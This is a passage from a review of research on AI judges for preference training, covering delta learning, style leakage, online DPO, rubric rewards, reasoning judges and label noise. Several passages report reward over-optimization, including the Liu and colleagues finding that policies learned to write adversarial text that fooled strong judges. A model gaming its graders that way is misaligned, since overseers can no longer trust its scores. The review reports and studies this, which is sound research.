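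Two pairings made the policy worse. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's answers as winners and the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model's answers as losers. The researchers suspect that even the losing answers were so much better than the policy's own that lowering their probability taught the policy to avoid good behaviour.

The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends on the cosine $\alpha$ of its angle with the ideal vector $\theta^*$, as $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. The student has cosine $\alpha_0$, the stronger teacher $\alpha_c$ and the weaker one $\alpha_r$. Training towards the first teacher's labels and away from the second's moves the student, on average, along the difference $v$ between the teachers' unit vectors. This improves the student at first if

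$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_v\rangle > 0$$

where $u_0$ and $u_v$ are the parts of the student's unit vector and of $v$ that lie at right angles to $\theta^*$. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is about 0.10. The second term measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces mistakes that the student already makes.

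The second term is close to zero when the teachers' errors point in random directions and the vectors have many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve this student, even though it is better than both. The proof doesn't cover errors that follow a pattern, and two language models from one family may differ in many consistent ways unrelated to quality.

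### When style gives away the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined such patterns. Suppose that the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. If the larger model's answer always wins, a classifier can guess the label from the bullet points alone. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the rates at which the models that write the winners and losers show some feature of style. If the models write their answers independently, the classifier's accuracy is

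$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

which here is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce it. A policy can then lower its DPO loss by learning to use bullet points, with no improvement in the answers themselves.

Curci and colleagues built preference data from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 0.6 billion parameters. The winning answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset with answers from many models and labels from a judge. To control partly for length, the researchers divided each answer's reward by its number of tokens in the DPO loss. The style of the mathematics answers still showed which model had written them. A classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold type and hash marks, separated winners from losers almost perfectly for one pair of models (area under the curve 100%, where guessing gives 50%) and fairly well for another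 (83%).

The resulting policies also performed much worse than the hypothesis predicts. An Ai2 model with 1 billion parameters initially averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks. Training on the judged dataset raised this by 4.80 points, while training on pairs from two models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The results were similar for six other models of up to 8 billion parameters. During training, policies learned to rank the two-model pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the judged pairs, but this did not lead to better benchmark scores. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies were exploiting style.

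The judged dataset also had answers from many more models, so these results do not show that the judge was responsible for the difference. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a third dataset with answers from nine models and no judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and took each pair's winner from a higher tier than its loser. Compared with pairs from two models, this raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B. It helped a third policy slightly and a fourth not at all, and the gains remained well below those from the judged data. The judge may account for the rest, but the pairs in the two datasets were also formed differently.

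It is unclear why Geng and colleagues' pairs worked and Curci and colleagues' did not. Curci and colleagues took their pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, mostly trained older or smaller policies, and used different prompts. They did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that did best in Geng and colleagues' study. Both results may be correct if some pairs of models differ mainly in quality and others mainly in style. A developer cannot tell from the parameter counts which kind a pair is.

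### How Olmo 3 used the idea

Ai2, whose team included Geng, adopted delta learning for its next family of open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. For both, the team built the DPO data as contrasting pairs, following the earlier study. DPO came after SFT and before reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

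For the Think models, the team reports gains at each of the three stages. It says the contrasting pairs extended the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. For the Instruct models, it added multi-turn conversations and adjusted answer lengths to encourage concise replies. The length adjustment was a sensible precaution, since larger models often write longer answers and a policy trained on the raw pairs might learn to do the same.

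These gains show that the method works in a full training recipe, but they don't by themselves show that it does at least as well as a judge would have. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 team found that judge labels and the size rule supply complementary signals and that neither is strictly better.

### What is left for the judge to decide

With the size rule, a developer doesn't have to judge answers but still has to know that the larger of two models is better on average. This is usually true within one family, but it can fail across families. Gemma 2 2B did clearly better on Curci and colleagues' benchmarks than Qwen1.5 4B, which has about twice as many parameters. For this reason, Curci and colleagues ranked the models in their nine-model dataset by benchmark scores, which exist only for skills that someone has already tested.

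Even when one model is known to be better on average, a judge can correct the labels on pairs where that model gave the worse answer. In Geng and colleagues' data, these were at most a fifth of pairs, those on which GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's answer, and correcting them did not raise the average score. A judge can also weaken the link between a model's style and the label. In the bullet-point example, if a judge reversed 19.5% of the labels for reasons unrelated to bullet points, a classifier that saw only the bullet points would be right 65% of the time instead of 75%. A judge that favours bullet points would weaken the link less, or even strengthen it. A large judge that favours long, heavily formatted answers might therefore be worse at weakening the link than a small judge that doesn't.

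Judging is much harder when the answers come from models of similar ability. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o may therefore disagree more on two good answers than on the pairs of unequal quality that the UltraFeedback procedure often produces.

A rule based on model size can't label two answers from the same policy. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO worked better when some of the pairs included an answer from the model they were about to train. The other answer in those pairs came from a different model, so a developer could still rank the two models in advance. When both answers come from the policy, as they often do in reinforcement learning, the label has to be based on their content.

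## Judges that score answers while training runs

Google's PaLM 2 XS, used as a direct scorer, and OpenAI's rule-checking graders both judged the policy's new answers during training. Such an online judge must run again whenever the developer restarts training with a different setting, whereas a developer can train any number of policies on one fixed set of labels.

The policy also adapts to an online judge, whereas a judge's mistake in a fixed dataset is just one wrong label among many. If an online judge slightly overrates answers with a particular feature, the policy writes more of them and gets more undeserved reward, which is how over-optimization starts. A small judge presumably has more of these biases.

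### Three PaLM 2 judges for the same policy

A second Google team, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tested how much the judge's size matters in this setting. Their paper, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, turned DPO into an online method. At each step the policy writes two answers to each of 128 prompts, the judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the DPO loss updates the policy. The judge compares each pair in both orders, using the detailed prompt from Lee and colleagues but without writing out its reasoning.

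The policy started as an SFT version of PaLM 2 XS and learned to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers trained it with PaLM 2 XS, S or L as the judge. Gemini Pro, another Google model, then compared each policy's summaries with those of four other models. These were the SFT model, a policy trained by ordinary offline DPO on human labels, and two policies trained with reward models, one based on human labels (RLHF) and the other on the L judge's labels (RLAIF).

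| Online judge | Win rate over SFT | Over offline DPO | Over RLAIF | Over RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

Judge size made a large difference here, unlike in the earlier Google experiment, which put a reward model between the judge and the policy. The policy trained with the XS judge roughly matched RLHF, as one had when Lee and colleagues used XS to score answers directly. But they never used L as a direct scorer, so they could not measure how much more a large judge would improve the policy.

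The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how often one policy would beat another. Depending on which shared opponent is used, the L judge's policy would beat the S judge's 75% to 84% of the time, and the S judge's would beat the XS judge's 59% to 63% of the time. The judges' agreement with people shows the opposite pattern, with a smaller gap between L and S than between S and XS. In Lee and colleagues' measurements, L led S by 4.2 points and S led XS by 11.1.

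Part of the L judge's lead may come from the setup. Guo and colleagues chose their training settings in preliminary experiments, presumably with the L judge. Online DPO with that judge also produced much longer summaries than the other methods. People still scored its summaries higher than the others at the same length, but there was no such comparison for the smaller judges' policies. Gemini Pro is also an imperfect evaluator and agreed with people on 69% of summary pairs. Human ratings do support ranking the largest judge, L, above the smallest, XS. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the L judge's policy 3.95 and the XS judge's policy 3.41, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF.

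A larger policy also benefited from a larger judge. On helpful dialogue, PaLM 2 S beat its SFT version in 77.4% of comparisons when trained with a smaller judge (XS) and 92.2% when trained with a larger one (L). Both policies also beat offline DPO on human labels, in 59.4% and 89.3% of comparisons respectively.

In another experiment, the researchers ran online DPO with the RLAIF reward model, which had learned from the L judge's labels, in place of the L judge itself. Gemini Pro preferred the resulting policy to the one trained directly with the L judge less than 30% of the time. Passing L's preferences through a reward model therefore made the policy much worse, which would help explain why the L judge's advantage over XS was so small in the earlier study.

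Changes to the judge's prompt showed that a policy closely follows its judge's preferences. When the researchers told the judge to prefer the shorter of two similarly good answers, the policy's answers fell from about 120 tokens to 90. A stronger instruction reduced them to 40, and human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26, only just above the SFT model's 3.19. An accidental preference in the judge would presumably affect the policy in the same way.

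The larger effect takes many more judge calls. Guo and colleagues saw a policy's behaviour change visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs. Judging each pair in both orders takes 512,000 calls. The fixed dataset in the earlier Google study had about 100,000 pairs, which the judge could label once in 200,000 calls. The longest online runs lasted about 12,000 steps, which would take roughly three million calls.

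### A 7B and a 34B judge for questions about images

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple made a similar comparison with models that answer questions about images. They used online DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6, an open model. One judge was a copy of the same 7B model and the other was the 34B version. They were mainly concerned with hallucination, which here means describing things that are not in the image.

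The 34B model was the better judge on existing preference data, but the policies trained with the two judges differed less. On VLFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4V, the 34B model picked the preferred answer in 90.9% of pairs and the 7B model in 79.1%. On RLHF-V, where people had corrected mistakes in models' answers, the figures were 93.9% and 81.9%.

| Benchmark | Before training | 7B judge | 34B judge |
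|---|---|---|---|
| MMHALBench-V (avoiding hallucination) | 2.75 | 2.72 | 2.94 |
| POPE (recognizing objects) | 86.40 | 86.54 | 86.49 |
| LLaVABench-in-the-Wild (open questions) | 80.85 | 81.55 | 82.61 |
| MMVet (knowledge and visual reasoning) | 43.94 | 40.73 | 43.26 |

The table omits two tests of short answers, on which the policies scored within 0.2 points of each other. The policy trained with the 34B judge did better on hallucination and slightly better on open questions. The second difference is probably within the noise, since the paper reports the untrained model's score on open questions as 80.85 in one table and 78.96 in another, which is a larger gap. The clearest difference is on MMVet, where training with the small judge lowered the policy's score by 3.2 points and training with the large one lowered it by 0.7.

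Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset reduced hallucination more than online training with either judge, with a score of 3.07. The dataset's rejected answers contained deliberately inserted mistakes. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that two new answers from the policy may not always provide such a strong signal about hallucination. If both answers contain hallucinations, or neither does, the model can learn little about avoiding them, even from a perfect judge.

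### From a checklist to a reward

More recent work often has the judge score an answer against a rubric instead of deciding which answer is better. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one question, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used rubrics for medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer. They varied the size of the judge and the format of its verdicts.

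For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, let $z_k$ be 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so an answer that meets every good criterion and has no faults scores 1.

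An answer to a question about iron supplements might earn 5 points for naming the stomach side effects, 3 for advising the reader to see a doctor before changing the dose, and 2 for suggesting taking the tablets with food, and lose 2 for being too wordy (these weights are invented). An answer that covers the side effects and the food but rambles scores $(5+2-2)/10 = 0.5$. If the judge wrongly decides that the answer also mentions the doctor, the score rises to 0.8. A judge that marks every criterion as true gives every answer 0.8, regardless of quality.

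Such ties matter because of the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy writes a group of answers, eight in this study, and the algorithm reinforces each answer according to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six get +0.47 each, the seventh −0.28 and the last −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but gets no information about which of the six is best. If all eight score the same, the group teaches it nothing.

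The rubric also increases the number of judge calls. In the study's standard format, the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, so scoring eight answers to a question with ten criteria would take 80 calls. At that rate, one pass through the training data, which has about 17,000 medical questions, would take over 1.3 million calls.

### A 3B judge against a 20B judge

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the newer Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. Each policy trained on either medical questions (RaR-Medicine) or scientific ones (RaR-Science). They then tested it on held-out questions from the same set and on a separate benchmark, HealthBench for medicine or ResearchQA for science. The larger GPT-OSS-120B, which took no part in the training, graded the test answers against their rubrics. The table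 gives the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs in which the judge wrote a critique before each verdict, as is usual.

| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3B | 0.140 ± 0.006 | 0.266 ± 0.004 | 0.371 ± 0.021 | 0.302 ± 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20B | 0.158 ± 0.014 | 0.280 ± 0.005 | 0.383 ± 0.005 | 0.334 ± 0.006 |
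| Qwen3-1.7B | 3B | 0.260 ± 0.005 | 0.313 ± 0.008 | 0.558 ± 0.006 | 0.516 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20B | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.321 ± 0.004 | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.522 ± 0.007 |

Training with the larger judge produced the higher mean score in seven of the eight comparisons. The gain averaged 0.019 for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.018 on HealthBench) and 0.004 for Qwen3-1.7B (0.001 on HealthBench). The choice of policy mattered far more than the choice of judge. With the same 3B judge, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.120 higher on HealthBench than Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is older and slightly smaller.

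The HealthBench result is less certain because scores varied between repeated runs. With the 20B judge, the 1.5B policy's scores had a standard deviation of 0.014, almost as large as its lead of 0.018. If each figure came from three runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.009, so the lead would be about two standard errors. The lead of 0.032 on RaR-Science is much more certain because both sets of runs varied little.

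GPT-OSS-120B might also favour the policies that GPT-OSS-20B trained, since the two models come from the same family and probably share some preferences. That would make the larger judge look better than it is.

### Asking for the verdict first

The researchers then changed only the order of the judge's output. The judge gave its verdict on each criterion first and its critique afterwards.

| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
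|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3B | 0.153 ± 0.005 | 0.275 ± 0.009 | 0.414 ± 0.018 | 0.346 ± 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20B | 0.160 ± 0.010 | 0.282 ± 0.008 | 0.366 ± 0.002 | 0.334 ± 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3B | 0.261 ± 0.010 | 0.324 ± 0.003 | 0.572 ± 0.006 | 0.528 ± 0.003 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20B | 0.261 ± 0.005 | 0.325 ± 0.002 | 0.571 ± 0.014 | 0.521 ± 0.009 |

All eight scores rose with the 3B judge, while some rose and others fell with the 20B judge. The 20B judge now led in only three of the eight comparisons, each time by less than 0.01. On ResearchQA, the 1.5B policy scored 0.414 with the 3B judge and 0.366 with the 20B judge, a gap much larger than the spread of either set of runs. The verdict-first format worked poorly for the 20B judge on this benchmark, but even its critique-first score of 0.383 was below the 3B judge's score.

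Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then give a verdict that matches it. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning helped mainly their larger judges.

A third format, with only a verdict, complicates the explanation. A critique written after the verdict can't change it, so this format differs from the verdict-first one only in what the prompt asks for. Yet with the 3B judge, the verdict-first format did better in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. The largest gap was 0.019, about as much as the 1.5B policy gained on HealthBench from the larger judge. Either the judge's verdicts are sensitive to small changes in the prompt, or repeated runs vary more than the standard deviations suggest.

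The advantage of the verdict-first format may not hold for larger models. In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge, the format raised scores on three of four benchmarks by at most 0.009 and lowered the score on RaR-Medicine from 0.533 to 0.498. Each score is the best from any checkpoint of a single run, so the spread between runs is unknown.

### When better verdicts don't make a better policy

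Zhang and colleagues also measured the judges' accuracy. They collected answers that the policies wrote during training and took the majority verdict of three stronger models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2) as the correct one. They conclude that more accurate verdicts do not always produce a better policy.

The 20B judge didn't need more accurate verdicts to train a better policy. When it rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, the policy was better in seven of eight comparisons, but the judge was less accurate in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy. The accuracy figures for the two formats are not quite comparable, because the researchers compared ratings with the three models' average score and gave partial credit for near misses.

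The researchers attribute the gain partly to ties. Ratings can separate two answers that both meet a criterion when one meets it more fully, and using ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting. This explanation is reasonable, but the share of ties predicts policy quality no better than accuracy does. When the 20B judge gave verdicts on Qwen3-1.7B's answers to medical questions without writing critiques, 69% of pairs tied, and all eight answers had the same reward in 39% of groups. When it wrote critiques first, those figures fell to 35% and 6%, but the policy's HealthBench score was nearly the same, at 0.261 compared with 0.262 without critiques.

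The two measures did give the same result for the order of verdict and critique. Judges that gave their verdict first were the most accurate in five of eight settings and usually produced the best policy.

Judge size mattered more with batching, where the judge checks the whole rubric in one call to save compute. The 3B judge became more lenient, especially towards criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. On scientific questions, the share of groups in which all eight answers tied rose from 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for the other. The 20B judge was much less affected. Batching lowered the policies' scores by 0.012 on average with the 3B judge and by 0.004 with the 20B judge. A small judge may therefore need a separate call for each criterion where a larger one needs only one call, which reduces the compute it saves.

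### Judges that reason before they score

Zhang and colleagues' judges wrote short critiques at most. Reasoning models can reason for hundreds of words before they decide, which gives developers another way to use compute on a judge of a given size. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways on tasks where no program can check the answer.

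The design follows OpenAI's scaling study. The gold standard was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its scores. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately. The reasoning judges learned from the gold model's scores and written reasoning, then went through a round of reinforcement learning. The researchers stopped at 8 billion parameters for these judges because larger ones cost too much to train and run.

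Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The researchers computed the reward from the judge's probabilities, as in Google's direct-scoring method.

Every policy trained by a non-reasoning judge over-optimized. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold model's score for their answers rose and then fell. A larger judge generally raised the peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths tried with that judge. Giving the 14B judge a rubric for each question, written by the gold model, raised its agreement with the gold model from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, but the policies still over-optimized.

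The 4B and 8B reasoning judges produced a different curve, in which the gold model's score rose throughout training, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to write adversarial text that misled the gold model and other strong judges, so the high scores are not evidence of better answers.

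The reasoning judges had learned from the gold model's reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses, and text that misled one would then tend to mislead the other. The non-reasoning judges may have had weaknesses that the gold model did not share, which would explain why the gold model's score fell when a policy exploited them. Consistent with this, reasoning judges trained without the gold model's reasoning agreed with the gold model almost as often (85.1 against 85.9 for the 4B judge), but their policies over-optimized in the usual way.

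Agreement on a fixed test set again predicted training results poorly. The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold model slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9), but only the policies trained with the 4B judge kept improving as scored by the gold model. At 1.7B parameters, reasoning delayed the decline in gold score but did not prevent it. The score peaked higher and then fell less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

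The amount of reasoning mattered too. The researchers trained 8B judges on reasoning of three lengths.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning per verdict | Agreement with the gold model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The policy trained with the low-effort judge over-optimized most severely, and the high-effort judge's policies reached the highest gold scores on average, though the same caution applies to those scores. In the table, the high-effort judge writes about 23 times as much per verdict as a low-effort judge of the same size, so parameter count is an incomplete measure of the compute a judge uses.

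Liu and colleagues point out that a reasoning judge can take at least as much compute as the policy, because it has to grade every answer the policy writes. They used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 3,840 GPU-hours for the judge alone.

Comparing answers in pairs takes even more computation. For a group of eight answers, a judge that scores them one at a time makes eight calls, while a pairwise judge has 28 pairs to compare, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. In the researchers' tests, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so they did not run larger experiments with it.

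## Why a large gap in label accuracy can leave a small gap in the policy

In Google's summarization experiment, the large judge agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs and the smallest on 62.7%, yet the policies trained on their labels differed by at most three points of win rate. The small judge's extra errors may have cancelled out over many labels, or fallen mostly on pairs where the choice hardly mattered. They may also have made its policy worse in ways the evaluation didn't detect.

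### Random errors and the number of labels

Suppose that one answer in every pair is truly better, and that a judge picks the wrong one with probability $e$, regardless of what the pair contains. Count a label as +1 if it favours the better answer and −1 if it favours the worse one. The average label is then

$$(1-e)\times(+1) + e\times(-1) = 1-2e$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the average is positive and the labels still favor the better answers, but more weakly. A judge that is wrong 30% of the time gives a signal 0.4 times as strong as a perfect judge's.

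It takes more labels to tell a faint signal from chance. Imagine that a reward model has to learn whether summaries that mention the poster's main worry are better. Each pair offers a little evidence, mixed with the effects of everything else that differs between the two summaries. Over $N$ pairs the evidence adds up in proportion to $N(1-2e)$, while chance variation grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. The ratio between them is proportional to

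$$\frac{N(1-2e)}{\sqrt{N}} = (1-2e)\sqrt{N}$$

To reach the same ratio as a perfect judge, the noisy judge therefore needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

| Share of labels wrong | Strength of signal, $1-2e$ | Labels needed to match 1,000 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1,560 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2,780 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6,250 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25,000 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100,000 |

Google's large judge, with 78.0% agreement, is 0.28 above chance, and the smallest, with 62.7%, is 0.127 above it. The ratio is 2.2, and its square is 4.9, so the small judge would need about 4.9 times as many labels to teach the same lesson. (If the labels were independent votes on one pair, the figure would be 6.6, because the spread of a single vote also depends on $e$.)

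The human labels used to measure agreement also contain errors. If these errors are independent of the judge's, the formula given earlier for noisy test labels implies that they shrink every judge's lead over chance by the same factor, so the ratio between two judges' leads stays the same. If people were wrong 15% of the time, the true accuracies of Google's two judges would be 90% and 68%, and the ratio would still be 2.2. This doesn't hold if judges and annotators share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, because they would then agree on some wrong labels.

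Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of the same form for DPO and the related losses IPO and SLiC. In their simplified model of how a language model represents its inputs, the number of labels needed to stay accurate grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$, apart from logarithmic terms. More labels are also needed when the two kinds of example are spread out and overlap. The proof covers training for a limited number of steps, as developers usually do when fine-tuning.

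The summarization dataset in Google's study had about 92,000 pairs. If the small judge's errors had been purely random, its labels should have been about as useful as 19,000 of the large judge's. Lee and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy had almost stopped improving by 5,000 labels, so the reward model trained on the small judge's labels should have been nearly as accurate as the one trained on the large judge's. It reached only 66.4%, compared with 74.2%. Random error can explain why the small judge's reward model was more accurate than the labels it was trained on, but some of the small judge's mistakes must have been of a kind whose effect more labels don't remove.

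Random errors also shrink the gaps between reward scores. By the formula given earlier for soft labels, the reward model learns to score the better answer in a clear pair 1.27 points higher at the large judge's error rate, and 0.52 points higher at the small judge's. Under a KL penalty, the smaller gap has the same effect as a penalty about 2.4 times as heavy, so the policy moves less. This is easy to fix by rescaling the rewards, which Razin and colleagues describe as common practice, or by lowering the penalty. Without either fix, researchers comparing the policies could mistake a difference in reward scale for a difference in label quality.

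### Errors that repeat and errors on near-ties

Suppose two judges are both right on 75% of pairs. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second always picks the longer answer, in a dataset where the longer answer is better 75% of the time. With a million labels, the first judge's reward model can come close to measuring true quality, because random mistakes average out. The second judge's reward model will learn to measure length, and more labels will only make it measure length more exactly. A policy trained against it will write longer and longer answers.

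*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes features like length as spurious correlations, which earn reward because they usually accompany good behaviour but have no value in themselves.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judges that apply the right criterion carelessly and judges that carefully apply the wrong one. Careless application probably produces nearly random errors, while a wrong criterion is more likely to produce the same mistake each time. In one of the paper's examples, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge gave "originality" a probability of 83% while listing its criteria for a story, but the annotator's reason for the preference was that the details were factually verifiable. If the judge does this for every story, its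 errors all push the policy in the same direction. On subjective tasks, judges trained on annotators' written reasons did 2 to 9 percentage points better than judges trained on the verdicts alone.

Errors on near-ties weaken the training signal less than errors spread evenly across all pairs. Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset differ by 3 points of true quality and the other half by 0.5. If a judge always picks the better answer, the preferred answer is better by 1.75 points on average. If the judge errs at random on 25% of all pairs, that advantage falls by half, to 0.875 points. A judge that gets every clear pair right and guesses on the rest is also wrong about 25% of the time, but its advantage is 1.5 points, or 86% of the perfect judge's. Tao and Li's 125-million-parameter judge behaved more like this last one, since it disagreed with crowdworkers mainly where the two answers were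 about equally good.

### Noise added on purpose

Two real judges can differ in both the number and the kind of errors they make, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) controlled both by corrupting correct labels. (They work at Google and are not the researchers behind OpenAI's scaling curves.) A 770-million-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter reward model, whose judgments they treated as correct, then introduced errors and trained the policy with DPO. The policy's win rate was the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored its answer above the SFT model's.

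The researchers added errors to the labels in three ways. First, they flipped a fixed share of labels at random. Second, they had the better answer win with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is its lead in gold score and a larger $\gamma$ means more mistakes, mostly on near-ties. Third, they added a random number to each gold score before comparing the two. They varied the error rate from 5% to 50% on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful dialogues, and ran each setting with 5 to 10 random seeds. Few of the experiments that compare real judges use that many.

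The win rate fell slowly at first as label errors increased. Below an error rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of error lowered it by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the policies still beat the SFT model more than half the time, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, they beat it less than half the time.

The derivation predicts a curve of this shape. A dataset with 20% of its labels wrong is worth as much as a correctly labeled dataset 36% its size, which is still plenty if the dataset is large. At an error rate of 45%, the figure falls to 1%. If each of the 93,000 training entries for summaries supplied four pairs, that 1% would be about 3,700 correct labels, enough to teach the policy something.

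Google's two PaLM 2 judges had apparent error rates of 22% and 37%, on either side of the point where this curve starts to steepen. A gap of that size should have produced a visible loss, larger than the three points that Lee and colleagues measured. One reason may be that the corrupted labels were all firm choices, while the small PaLM 2 judge's labels were probabilities, many of them probably too close to 50% to do much harm when they were wrong.

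One result of the experiment contradicts the argument about near-ties. At the same error rate, all three kinds of noise did about the same harm, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters and the type does not. This may be because they measured quality by win rate, which gives the same credit for a tiny improvement as for a large one, so it can't show that mistakes on near-ties reduce quality only slightly. Tao and Li averaged the gold scores, which does show it. The experiment's pairs also came from a single model, so clear differences between two answers were probably less common than in a dataset that mixes weak and strong models.

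Removing doubtful pairs helped with the two kinds of noise that cluster on near-ties. Keeping only pairs on which the gold model was at least 80% confident discarded more than half the data but improved the policy at every error rate. The filter did not help with random reversals, which are as common among clear pairs as among doubtful ones, and a very strict filter left too little data. The filter also relied on the gold model's scores, which a developer would not have. Stronger KL penalties and more dropout, a standard defence against overfitting, mostly failed to help and sometimes did harm.

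None of the three corruptions is a consistent bias, so the experiment tests the milder kind of error. A real small judge that prefers long or flattering answers could do more damage at the same error rate.

In a similar test on newer models, Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, IPO and SLiC on questions that test for particular attitudes, such as a desire to remove safety precautions, and reversed up to half of the labels. Accuracy on new questions fell slowly at first and then almost in a straight line towards chance. Accuracy stayed high with more reversed labels when the model already represented an attitude's two answers very differently. This separation depended on the model as well as the data. For one attitude it measured 3.3 in Llama 3.2 3B, 5.1 in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned 8B model, and the models with greater separation tolerated more reversed labels. A larger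 policy may therefore be less affected by a poor judge's errors. Im and Li measured whether the trained model ranked answers correctly, but not the quality of what it wrote.

### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* seems to show that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. Its experiments used long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with 3,853 training examples and 948 test examples. The researchers trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved them at many stages between 2 and 5,730 training steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used PPO to train T5 policies of three sizes against the saved models, and stopped a run if the policy had moved too far from its starting point. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward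 model of intermediate accuracy.

The researchers suspect that the most accurate reward models were overfitted and gave less useful rewards. On relevance, the reward model that trained the best policy gave higher and more varied scores than the most accurate one. On factuality, its scores were higher but less varied, and on completeness they were lower but more varied, so neither the level nor the variation of the scores explains the result on its own.

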